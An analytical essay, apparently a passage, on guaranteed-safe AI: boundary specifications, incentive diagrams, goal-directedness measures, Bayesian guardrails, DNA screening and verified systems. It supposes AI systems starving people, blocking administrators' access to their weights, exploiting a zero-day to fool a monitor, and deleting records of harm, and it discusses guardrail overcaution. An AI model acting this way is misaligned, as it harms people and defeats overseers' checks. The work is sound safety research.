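With a well-chosen blanket, the idea works well for violence and pandemics, but it still does not prevent deaths from cancer. This gap limits what the AI will do for people, but does not give the AI a way to attack them.

Surgery deliberately crosses the patient's boundary. When a critic raised it as a counterexample, a defender of boundaries replied that there is no conflict if the patient has consented, but added that consent doesn't always excuse a violation. The specification therefore needs a variable for consent and a rule about who decides for an unconscious patient. Hospitals already treat a signed form as consent and turn to next of kin when the patient is unconscious. But a signature is a weaker safeguard against a system that can talk people into signing, which brings back the problem of defining manipulation.

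Persuasion is a harder problem for the boundary idea, because words enter through the eyes and ears, as the boundary allows. A lie and a weather forecast both satisfy the independence condition. To exclude the lie, the specification would need a further limit on sensory input. The only such limit so far that avoids defining manipulation is the one on the number of bits.

The difficulty with pollution is one of degree. A chimney puts a few molecules of pollutant into every lung for miles around, so a rule against any pollution would forbid the chimney and probably every kitchen stove. Allowing some pollution requires a numerical limit, which people would get from toxicologists, who work out what dose does harm.

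The night watchman's formula also gives odd results for pollution. A plan that violates a million people's boundaries by 0.01 each scores −0.01, while a plan that violates one person's boundary by 0.02 scores −0.02, so the formula ranks the first plan higher. By the same arithmetic, a plan in which one citizen dies scores no better than a plan in which everyone does. This matters little if the specification only requires a score near 0, since both plans fail. The problem is serious if a system maximises the score but cannot prevent every murder, because after one death, protecting anyone else would not improve the score.

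The same critic described an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. The AI would starve everyone without crossing any boundary. The defender suggested that the AI had in effect made a promise, and that breaking it was a kind of theft. Dalrymple's resource term may be a better answer, if the baseline includes enough food.

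The philosopher William D'Alessandro pointed out that philosophers have debated constraints of this kind since at least Robert Nozick's work in the 1970s, and he encouraged enthusiasts for boundaries to read that literature rather than reinvent it. Nozick asked, for instance, whether it is acceptable to cross someone's boundary and compensate them afterwards, and he recognised that a ban on all pollution would forbid too much.

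D'Alessandro also recommended the literature on republicanism, which contrasts non-interference with non-domination. A kind master may never interfere with a servant, but the servant still lives at the master's mercy. People who depend on an AI for food are in the same position, even if it never stops feeding them. A specification that rules this out has to refer to what the system *could* do to people, not only to what it does.

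D'Alessandro expects any sufficiently powerful rule-following AI to behave in surprising ways, because the wording of the rules determines only part of its behaviour. The rest depends on how the designers operationalise the concepts, weigh violations of different sizes, and treat small probabilities. D'Alessandro agrees that the risk is lower for a weak system with few such design choices and a limited range of actions.

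None of this requires a general theory of agents as long as people write the world model. They can list whom the specification protects, as Dalrymple does with the word "citizens", and argue about consent and pollution as lawmakers do. But if the AI learns its own world model, nobody will have labelled anything in it as a person. Dalrymple hoped that boundaries would still make sense in "alien and shifting predictive ontologies", so that a verifier could find the people by their structure. This would require a condition that people satisfy and candle flames do not, which is a large part of what a theory of agency would have to provide.

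### Incentives in a diagram

A specification can also restrict the AI system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues propose several conservative predicates, one of which forbids the system from having any incentive to influence the outside world. A verifier can check this predicate only if "incentive" is defined.

The most practical definition comes from causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, each variable is a decision, a chance event or a utility, and an arrow runs from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that an agent optimising a variable has an incentive to control whatever lies on the path between its decision and that variable.

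A system that recommends articles might earn a reward for clicks. Its choice of articles affects readers' opinions, and their opinions affect what they click on, so the path from decision to reward runs through the readers' opinions. The system therefore has an incentive to change them. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a fixed model predicts from the opinions readers held beforehand. The system's choices cannot affect those earlier opinions, so this change removes both the path and the incentive.

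A computer can quickly check even a large diagram for such paths, so this method is ready to use. But the result depends on the diagram being right and on the system optimising the utility in it. A trained network may have learned to pursue something else, as did the agent that went right instead of collecting coins. A recommender with no incentive to change opinions can still change them by accident.

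### Finding the agent by experiment

The diagram may also be wrong about which variables are decisions. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, observe that researchers often assume a diagram without much justification, and that mistakes in it can lead to errors in the safety analysis. They define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects, and propose to find agents by experiment.

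In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. By choosing right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and by choosing left, with probability 0.3. The experimenters then put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, and repeat the trial until the mouse has had a chance to learn this. The two probabilities have now swapped, and the mouse goes left. From enough experiments of this kind, an algorithm can work out which variable is a decision and which objective it serves. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe fails the test, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

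Pedestrians pass the test, so counts of how often they step off the kerb may no longer be accurate once there are cars that always brake.

The definition is awkward to use in a specification that forbids agents, because the ban would permit a frozen policy that someone had trained to seize a power station. A thermostat is not an agent under the definition, because it would carry on as before if the heater began to cool the room. But the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently. Similarly, the process that trains a reinforcement-learning system is an agent, but the finished policy generally is not, because it has stopped adapting.

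Kenton and colleagues say that people looking for goal-directed behaviour often need to count the process that created a system as part of that system. That seems right, but it means a verifier has to examine the creation process too. To apply the test, engineers would have to retrain the system in altered worlds and see whether its policy changes, which takes little compute in a small simulation but a great deal for a large model. The test also gives only a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott and colleagues add that people must first label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them.

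### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues offer a score instead. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, compares two predictions. One assumes that the system acts at random. The other assumes that it pursues a utility function U with some degree of competence β, so that it takes action a with a probability proportional to e^(βU(a)). For a single decision among k actions, the score is

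max over β of E[log P_β(a) − log(1/k)].

The score therefore says how much better the goal predicts the behaviour than chance does, with β set as favourably as possible.

If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β predicts that rate exactly. The average log-probability of its choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative.

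MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on agents in a small grid beside a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent act more randomly. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to four, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent aimed for it. They warn that the calculation may be intractable for large problems and requires running various policies in the environment. For now, researchers can measure goal-directedness this way in small simulated worlds.

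A specification that set an upper limit on the score would have a further problem, because a low score doesn't show that a goal is absent. Suppose a mouse goes straight for the cheese when the lights are off, which happens in 1 trial out of 100, and tosses a coin to decide whether to go for it in the other 99. It heads for the cheese 50.5% of the time overall, and its score for wanting cheese is about 0.00005, so the mouse would fall under nearly any limit. MacDermott and colleagues point out a similar gap when the system has a goal that nobody thought to measure. At the other extreme, any system that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score for "wanting" to produce its own outputs, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would mean little.

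One of their theorems suggests a more conservative rule, which is to require a low score for the state of the world tomorrow. If the system's decisions can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, the system is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards anything next week. A low score for tomorrow would therefore imply a low score for every later goal, including those nobody has thought of. But a warehouse robot that does its job would fail, because tomorrow's state includes the boxes it has delivered. The score would also still be an average, so rare situations would count for little.

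Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy for finding some as any other. If the maze does contain cheese, the mouse might want this piece, or any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in one maze may fit all of these goals. They describe a later method by Everitt and colleagues that estimates a system's capabilities and then checks how fully the system uses them. This helps to distinguish a mouse that can't find the cheese from one that isn't interested, but it doesn't identify the mouse's goal.

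Some researchers look inside the system instead. Xu and Rivera, for example, trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that these classifiers also cannot tell a goal, such as winning a tennis match, from a slightly more specific version of it, such as winning by a certain margin.

The objection that the measure is not objective matters less here than it might elsewhere, because every guarantee in guaranteed-safe AI is relative to a model, and an engineer can stipulate which goal the specification is about. Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections is harder to answer. If two mice compete for the cheese, one that moves away might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell, and each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning. The time that known methods need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.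 This objection is relevant to any AI system under human supervision, because the supervisor is another agent.

### Building a system without goals

Developers could try to build a system that has no goals, instead of measuring goals in a finished one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another answers questions by working out what those theories imply. Both keep track of their uncertainty. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

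A system that only makes predictions can still influence events. Suppose that if it forecasts a 5% chance of a run on a bank, customers stay calm and the true chance is 5%, but if it forecasts 95%, they panic and the true chance is 95%. Both forecasts are accurate, so the system's choice between them determines how likely a run is. Bengio and colleagues propose reducing this risk by restricting the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. That question has only one correct answer, but the answer may be wrong for the world in which people do hear it.

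They would also keep the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the real world, and avoid memory that persists between questions. Because these rules concern how the system is built, an auditor can check whether the developers followed them, but this check doesn't measure how agentic the finished network is.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 framework, similarly argued in a comment on Ammann's post that a powerful AI that accepts only formal problems, and returns solutions with proofs, could solve anything people want solved without having goals of its own. He was replying to Hatfield-Dodds's objection that such tools are unstable, which he took to mean that someone can trivially turn a powerful tool into a powerful agent. For example, a user could ask a Scientist AI which of a thousand plans is most likely to make them rich, and then have a program carry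 out that plan. The combination would adapt if the world worked differently, so it is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, even though the predictor inside it is not. Omohundro's answer is to put a gatekeeper between the AI and the world that lets through only proven actions, which protects people whether or not the system behind it is an agent.

### Limits in place of a theory

An engineer can restrict a system in many ways without deciding whether it is an agent. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, doubt that a canonical definition is worth seeking. They treat agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. On this view, a sponge larva that swims towards the light has a little agency, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room.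 "Agent" would then be a poor predicate, because any threshold would be arbitrary. But a specification can limit several of these capacities separately. It might forbid learning after deployment, or planning more than an hour ahead. Bengio and colleagues suggest similar restrictions on how much a system knows, what actions it can take and how far ahead it plans.

Goal-directedness is the hardest capacity to limit in this way. A system that plans only one hour ahead can still keep a long project going if it leaves itself notes.

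Specifications need a theory of agency most when they certify what a system is trying to do. If the world model includes people, measured bounds on their behaviour can be enough, and a rule that protects people can list whom it covers. But a certificate that a system has no dangerous goals must also cover goals that nobody has thought to test for, and no existing measure can rule those out.

Engineers can sometimes forbid an act instead of a goal. As an example of a worrying goal, Rajcic and Søgaard give a language model that tries to block administrators' access to its weights. It is hard to define what counts as having that goal, but much easier to keep the access controls on a separate machine and prove that the model cannot change them.

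## Whether conservative specifications stay both safe and useful

A language model can still do nearly all of its work if it is forbidden to change the machine that holds its access controls. Other prohibitions prevent much more useful work. For example, a car that must never hit a pedestrian, whatever the pedestrian does, has to stay parked. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI need specifications that people can write and that exclude the dangerous actions while still allowing most of the useful ones.

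Suppose a company makes DNA to order and receives 10,000 orders, of which 100 would be dangerous to fill. The table shows how four rules might sort the orders. All the numbers are invented.

| Rule | Safe, allowed | Safe, forbidden | Unsafe, allowed | Unsafe, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every order | 9,900 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Forbid sequences from known pathogens | 9,850 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
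| Forbid anything that might enter human cells | 6,900 | 3,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Forbid every order | 0 | 9,900 | 0 | 100 |

The rule about known pathogens allows over 99% of the safe orders, but it also allows 20 dangerous ones, and someone looking for gaps could find them. The rule about human cells is the kind a conservative specification is meant to use. It forbids 30% of the safe orders, but the share of value lost could be higher. If the 100 most valuable safe orders account for half the value of all the safe ones, and all 100 involve entering cells, the company loses about 65% of the value.

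Forbidding every order is perfectly safe, and a proof that the company obeys this rule would be a vacuous guarantee. A guarantee can also be vacuous because it rules out almost nothing. The company could prove that it sells only strings of the letters A, C, G and T, but that would still allow it to sell the smallpox genome.

The number of safe orders a rule forbids depends on which orders the world model describes differently. If two orders have the same description in the model, the rule must treat them alike. A safe rule must therefore forbid every order that shares a description with a dangerous one. A coarse model is easier to write, but more safe orders will share a description with a dangerous one and be forbidden.

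### Screening for viruses

Dickson argued that nobody should expect a provably safe DNA synthesis machine, because predicting how dangerous a virus is would mean simulating a whole human body at the molecular level. Ammann replied that it might take such a simulation to predict how many times an infected person will cough, but that showing a virus cannot infect anyone is much easier. For each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, one models whether the pair could let the virus in. Each comparison involves only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 kinds of human surface protein, there are 30,000 comparisons, which is a lot of work but far less than simulating a body.

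The rule forbids any sequence whose proteins could get into human cells. As Ammann points out, this includes some helpful gene therapies. Many of these use a modified virus to carry a working gene into the patient's cells. A simpler rule against binding to human cells would forbid even more, including many useful drugs. It would probably also forbid several Covid vaccines, which contain the genetic code for the protein that the coronavirus uses to attach to cells.

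The rule may also miss dangerous viruses. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model that included only the proteins might classify influenza as harmless. This would be an error about biology, which engineers could correct by adding the sugars to the model.

Other gaps would remain even if the biology were perfect. Some bacteria make people ill without entering their cells, and a crop disease could cause a famine without infecting anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader specification for DNA screening, which rejects sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage human health. A microbe that makes a poison could satisfy Ammann's rule but violate this broader one. Neither specification clearly covers the crop disease. The formula about membranes contains no concept of harm, but people need one to decide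 whether these omissions matter. The omissions don't matter if the aim is only to stop new viruses from infecting people.

Ammann's full plan goes beyond the strict rule. A screening system tags every sequence with significant potential for entering cells, including sequences that someone could make from the order on a laboratory bench. Researchers then look for an antibody against each potential threat, and the company refuses only the sequences for which no antibody can work. Hospitals can make the antibodies when they need them, and a monitoring system searches environmental samples of genetic material for the tagged sequences. Ammann says this is too hard for current technology and offers it partly as an illustration.

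The plan would probably allow many gene therapies, but it guarantees less. The strict rule would keep the virus out of human cells, whereas the looser one would only ensure that doctors could neutralise it after someone had found it, by which time some people might already be ill. Anyone who adopts the looser rule is judging that a small outbreak is an acceptable risk and a pandemic isn't. That judgement about harm is fairly easy to make, but it isn't part of the model of cell membranes.

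### Code with an unknown flaw

Experts could try to write an exception for gene therapies because they are a recognisable group, but sometimes nobody knows how to separate safe actions from dangerous ones. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a screen that shows which Python program is running on a computer. The specification requires only that the screen be correct. But an AI system could submit a program that tampers with the screen by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't know about. Roger asks whether the world model would have to include every such flaw, or whether someone would have to verify all the computer's software and hardware, and how much that would cost.

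In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, Greenblatt used the example to argue that if the world model cannot distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown flaw, a rule based on it must either forbid both or allow both. A conservative rule would forbid both, and then "we'd never be able to run any code". Greenblatt thought a model that could tell them apart would probably need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI system it was checking.

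Adding probabilities doesn't solve this. Suppose that one program in 10,000 contains an exploit and the model can't distinguish it from the others, so it assigns every program a risk of 0.01%. If the risk limit is 0.001%, the computer can't run anything, and if the limit is 0.1%, it runs everything, including the exploits. If a capable and hostile AI system were choosing the programs, far more than one in 10,000 would contain an exploit.

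One reply to Roger was that the verifier could judge individual actions instead of the whole computer. It would have to show only that a particular program is extremely unlikely to exploit a flaw in the computer, not that the computer has no flaws. For example, a rule could allow only programs that do arithmetic in a fixed block of memory and never open a file or use the network. A flaw in the network software would then make no difference. Engineers would still have to verify the part of the computer that does the arithmetic, and the rule would forbid most programs people want to run. Roger agreed that actions should be easier to judge, but doubted at the time that anyone was close to a method with few enough false alarms to be competitive.

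### What the model can leave out

Skalse replied to Greenblatt that a world model only has to predict the variables that matter for the specification, within the range of outputs the AI system may produce. Engineers already rely on this when they prove narrow properties of software and bridges, and Skalse asked why models could not also leave out much of the world's complexity on a medium or large scale.

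Greenblatt also asked how anyone could act if they had to be conservative over a million models at once. Skalse answered that models can disagree about nearly everything and still agree on what matters. The chance that a random building on Earth has any particular floor plan may be less than one in a million, but it almost certainly has a door and a roof. If a specification is only about the roof, disagreement about the floor plan doesn't matter.

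Skalse used chess to show why checking a system can be simpler than building it. Suppose developers want to be sure that nobody can beat their chess program in *n* moves or fewer. They could ask people to play against it and fix every weakness the players find, but the players might miss some. Or they could train a second network to model the rules of chess, estimate how often it makes a mistake, and prove that, according to that model, nobody can beat the program in *n* moves or fewer. Learning the rules of chess is much easier than learning to play well, so the developers can trust the second network more than the chess program. Skalse conceded that the chess program might steer towards positions where the second network is wrong.

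Skalse's argument is most convincing where there is a bottleneck. A virus has to get into a cell before it can multiply, which is why Ammann can ignore the rest of the body. Roger's screen has no bottleneck, because a flaw almost anywhere in the computer might affect the screen. Engineers could perhaps build one, for instance by having a separate device read the computer's memory and control the screen. They would then have to verify that device and its connection to the memory, a much smaller job than verifying everything else.

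### Errors over many steps

Even a good model is sometimes wrong, and small errors accumulate. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If a verifier proves that a policy satisfies the specification for *n* steps in the model, then the policy should satisfy it in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Here ε is best read as the chance of an error at a step if there have been none so far.

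| Chance of error per step | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 0.005% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 90.5% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.999% | 99.9% | 90.5% |

The warehouse robot decides what to do ten times a second, or 288,000 times in an eight-hour shift. If its model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each decision, the guarantee for the whole shift is 75%. To guarantee 99%, the chance of an error at each decision would have to be about one in 29 million.

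The robot may be much safer than this, because the formula gives only a lower bound. Most errors in the model won't cause an accident. Errors also tend to cluster, so in a warehouse where nobody runs, a model that assumes people walk will be right all day. But relying on this extra safety adds an assumption to the proof.

Verifying the robot for shorter periods does not help by itself. With an error rate of one in 1,000, each run of 100 steps has a guarantee of 90.5%, but a hundred such runs in a row have a guarantee of 0.005%. A monitor that caught 99% of the errors in time would help, because it would reduce the effective rate to one in 100,000 and raise the guarantee for 10,000 steps to 90.5%.

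The designers could also make the model more conservative, but the robot would then be less useful. The warehouse robot's clearance of 3.53 metres is based on the assumption that nobody moves faster than 1.5 metres per second. If the model allows for people who run at 3 metres per second, the clearance grows to 5.26 metres. For people who sprint at 6 metres per second, it is 8.71 metres, and in a busy warehouse somebody will nearly always be closer than that.

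### A bound over plausible theories

All these proofs use a single model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent* instead considers many theories of the world at once and estimates the risk of each action just before an AI system takes it. The paper treats harm as an event, H, that either happens or doesn't, and leaves the definition of harm to future work.

The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, although nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the member who is right may be outvoted, but it will never underestimate the danger if it always follows its most worried member. The paper also takes the theories' probabilities into account, since some are more plausible than others.

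Suppose that, given the data so far, three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and they predict that an action will cause harm with probabilities of 1%, 20% and 90%. The weighted average risk is 15.6%, which is much too low if the most pessimistic theory is true. The cautious method multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm it predicts, which gives 0.006, 0.06 and 0.09. The third product is the largest, so the method uses that theory's prediction of 90% as its estimate of the risk.

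With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable, and from then on this method never underestimates the risk. To prove this, let p and h be the probability of the chosen theory and the harm it predicts, and let p\* and h\* be the same for the true theory. The chosen theory has the largest product, so p × h ≥ p\* × h\*. Since p is no larger than p\*, h must be at least h\*. The estimate can also fall as evidence improves. If the three probabilities change to 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%, the first theory has the largest product and the estimate drops to 1%.

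This result doesn't show when there is enough data. It also requires every observation to be an independent draw from the same distribution, but an AI system's actions change what it later observes. Bengio and co-authors therefore prove another bound that does not require independence. It relies on evidence rarely counting very heavily against the true theory. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the probability assigned to the true theory never falls below δ times its starting value. For example, if the true theory starts at 1%, there is at most a 5% chance that it will fall below 0.05%.

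A guardrail can therefore keep a list of theories that are still plausible enough, and block any action that is too dangerous according to at least one of them. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, the true theory is always on the list with a probability of at least 1 − δ. When the true theory is always on the list, the guardrail never underestimates the risk of an action.

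That protection can block actions that are very unlikely to cause harm. In the example with 1% and 5%, α has to be below 0.05%, so a theory with a probability of 0.1% stays on the list and can be enough to block an action. If the action is certain to cause harm under this theory and harmless under all the others, the average risk is 0.1%, but the guardrail treats it as 100%.

The bounds also require the true theory to be among those considered, with a starting probability above zero. Suppose one theory says that a coin lands heads 90% of the time, another says 10%, and the coin is fair. When heads lead tails by three, the evidence favors the first theory by 729 to 1, and when tails lead by three, it favors the second by the same ratio. The evidence keeps swinging between the two theories however long the tosses continue. A warehouse guardrail whose theories all assume that nobody runs could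 likewise assign a very high probability to a wrong theory.

### What caution cost in the experiment

Bengio and co-authors tested these guardrails on an "exploding bandit", a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each of ten features is either present or absent on each arm, and a hidden list determines which features count. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that count, and rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent can see the arms' features but has to work out the hidden list from its rewards. It starts with 1,024 equally probable theories, one for each possible list.

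If a reward is higher than the best arm's average, the machine explodes and the agent dies. Each pull of the best arm therefore has a 50% chance of causing an explosion. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. The guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a threshold C, and the episode ends if it blocks all ten arms.

Under these rules, even an agent that already knows the hidden list faces a trade-off. Suppose the best arm has an average reward of 5, and the agent picks one arm and keeps pulling it. The following figures are calculated from the rules, not taken from the experiment.

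| Arm's average reward | Chance of exploding per pull | Chance of dying within 25 pulls | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | almost 100% | 10 |
| 4 | 15.9% | 98.7% | 25 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 44% | 58 |
| 2 | 0.13% | 3.3% | 49 |
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.08% | 25 |

Up to a point, caution increases the reward, because a dead agent earns nothing. Moving from the arm that averages 3 to the one that averages 2 reduces the reward by about 15% and makes death much less likely. Moving on to the arm that averages 1 cuts the remaining reward by about half and prevents only a few more deaths.

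The experiment ran for 10,000 episodes at each setting. One guardrail used the true theory, which a real guardrail would not have. It prevented all deaths when C was small enough, but at C = 0.1 a fair number of agents still died. According to the paper, if every action had a 10% chance of causing death, about 93% of agents would die within 25 steps. The risk compounds as in (1 − ε)ⁿ, so a limit that sounds strict for one action can be very loose for a whole episode.

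With a guardrail that averaged over the theories, there were also no deaths at small values of C. At larger values, slightly more agents died than with the cheating guardrail, and they earned somewhat less reward. The performance of the guardrail with the list of plausible theories depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and the agents died early with little reward. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so few agents died but they earned little, and raising C didn't help much. At middling values of α, it did about as well as averaging.

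The theorem gives its strongest guarantees at the values of α where the guardrail was least useful. Each theory starts with a probability of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. At large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of the most dangerous arm. The paper lists overcaution as an open problem, because the bounds don't limit how much a guardrail can overestimate the risk.

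### Doubt about what counts as harm

Harm has an exact definition for the slot machine. Bengio and co-authors expect that people may instead have to specify it in ordinary language, and that the theories would then differ about what the words mean as well as how the world works. As with a range of learned harm predicates, the system is safe if the right interpretation is among those considered, but any other interpretation can also block useful actions.

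If a system may take only actions that are safe under every interpretation, its usefulness depends on how much the interpretations agree. Suppose each one rules out 10% of useful actions. If they all rule out the same ones, the system keeps 90% however many interpretations there are. If the exclusions are independent, ten interpretations leave about 35% and fifty leave about 0.5%. The interpretations would probably agree closely about collisions with people, but together they could easily rule out nearly all advice that might upset someone or change their mind.

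The method does deal well with one ambiguity, between "harm has happened" and "somebody has recorded harm". Both interpretations fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. A guardrail that keeps both would block an action that injures a worker and deletes the record, because the action is harm under the first interpretation. The paper also suggests that if tampering with the records itself counts as harm, a system could try never to do it.

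Dalrymple thinks this kind of plan is most likely to fail through paralysis, in which the system does nothing. A critic suggested that a system could instead satisfy a cautious specification by locking the world into whichever path seemed least harmful. If the only requirement was to have no more than one catastrophe in a thousand years, most futures that met it might be ones nobody wants. Dalrymple would penalise plans for fixing more facts about the future than the goal requires. The critic replied that people want many of those facts fixed, because the specification leaves out much of what they care about.

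The same critic asked what specification would allow an AI system to change someone's ideas radically without driving them insane. Dalrymple's example of a valuable task that people could probably specify is having robots install solar panels without hurting animals or permanently altering existing structures. It avoids the critic's problem because the robots would talk to people only through a highly structured script. The script would hardly limit these robots, since installing solar panels takes very little conversation, but it would make an AI tutor or therapist almost useless.

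## What formal specifications have covered in practice

Engineers were proving that real systems meet written specifications long before anyone proposed guaranteed-safe AI. The properties they chose to specify show how far such work can go without defining harm.

### A kernel and a helicopter

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that shares out memory and processor time and passes messages between programs. In *seL4* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its C code behaves only in ways that a much simpler abstract specification allows. For every request a program can make, the specification describes which permissions the kernel checks and how its memory changes. It doesn't allow the kernel to crash or read past the end of a buffer, so the proof rules these out.

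Researchers later proved that a program running on seL4 can change only the data it has permission to change, and that it cannot learn about data it has no permission to read, except perhaps from the timing of events. Permission is well defined here because it is a token that the kernel stores and checks, so the contents of memory determine whether a program has it. The proofs don't cover whether the person who handed out the token had any right to do so, which is close to the problem of legitimate authority in corrigibility.

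From 2012 to 2017, the HACMS programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, put verified components, including seL4, into a quadcopter and a helicopter that could carry a crew. The specifications covered properties such as memory safety, isolation between parts of the computer, and accepting commands only from an authenticated ground station. In one test, professional attackers started with access to the part of the helicopter's computer that ran a camera, but could not get from there to the flight controls. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a 2026 letter by Ammann in SoTA Letters, cites HACMS as a demonstration that the approach works, but concedes that formal methods are still a tool for specialists.

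None of these properties limits where the helicopter goes, so an authorised operator could fly it into a hillside without violating any of them. The engineers relied on the undisputed, everyday judgement that a hijacked helicopter is dangerous.

### Where the bugs were

Formally verified systems still have bugs. Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested three verified systems that run on several computers and must stay consistent when machines crash or messages are lost. They found 16 bugs, none in the protocols the proofs covered. Eleven were in unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

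Many of the eleven came from wrong assumptions about the system's surroundings. For example, one proof relied on the network never delivering a message twice, but the connecting code used a network protocol that sometimes delivers duplicates. Assuming that nobody runs in a model of a warehouse is the same kind of mistake.

In one of the specification bugs, the developers meant each request to take effect exactly once, but the specification also allowed it to take effect twice. The meaning of "exactly once" was already clear, so a better theory of the concept would not have helped. Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the counts depend partly on where Fonseca and colleagues looked. Still, this bug shows that people can understand a concept clearly and leave it out of the specification.

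Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert had bugs despite extensive peer review. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which of its properties have been proved.

### Rules for driving

A kernel's specification can ignore people, but a specification for driving cannot. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules about what each driver must do to prevent collisions. One rule is to keep far enough behind the car in front. Let v be the rear car's speed and w the front car's. In the worst case, the rear car takes t seconds to react, accelerates at a during that time and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B. The safe distance is

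vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − w²/2B,

or zero if that is negative. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, t is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, the same as the familiar two-second rule gives.

If the front car hits a lorry and stops dead, it slows much more sharply than the formula assumes. The car behind would need about 65 metres to stop, so if it was following 40 metres behind, it could hit the wreck at about 14 metres per second. Its passengers might be badly hurt, but under the rules the rear car is not to blame, because it kept the required distance.

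The rules guarantee that a car following them will not cause a collision, and that there will be no collisions if everyone follows them. They therefore depend on a concept of blame, as Mitsch and colleagues' conditions for robots did, and they define it by stipulation. They include no reference to injuries or drivers' intentions. Somebody still has to choose the numbers, and so decide what counts as reasonable driving. If a regulator sets B at 6 instead of 8, the distance falls to 32 metres.

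*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi et al., 2019) covers situations in which a car has to break some rule. A rulebook is a set of rules, some ranked above others, and each rule scores how badly a course of events violates it. Suppose the rule against hitting people ranks above the rule against hitting property, which ranks above the rule about staying in lane. Then a car that must either hit a child or swerve across the line and scrape a parked van should swerve, however expensive the van is.

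A rulebook's ranking of its rules can be incomplete. If nobody has ranked hitting property against hitting animals, the rulebook does not determine whether a plan that hits a fence is better than one that hits a dog. People can therefore adopt a rulebook without agreeing about everything, and different countries can rank the rules differently. People still need some idea of harm to rank the rules and score violations. Whoever writes the rule about hitting people must decide, for example, whether one collision at high speed is worse than two at low speed.

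### The worked examples in the 2024 paper

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes eight possible applications, each with a specification of a sentence or two. The table lists the main terms that each specification leaves undefined.

| Application | Terms left undefined |
|---|---|
| Translating code into another language | None, once engineers have defined equivalence and listed the security flaws to exclude |
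| Managing a data centre | Few, since contracts, laws and access rules supply most of them |
| Driving a car | Depends on the rules in the rulebook |
| Rewriting old software without its bugs | "Intended function" |
| Screening DNA orders | "Negatively affect human health", "flourishing" |
| Helping people at home with a robot | "Harm", people's "needs" |
| Diagnosing diseases and advising patients | "Effective" treatment |
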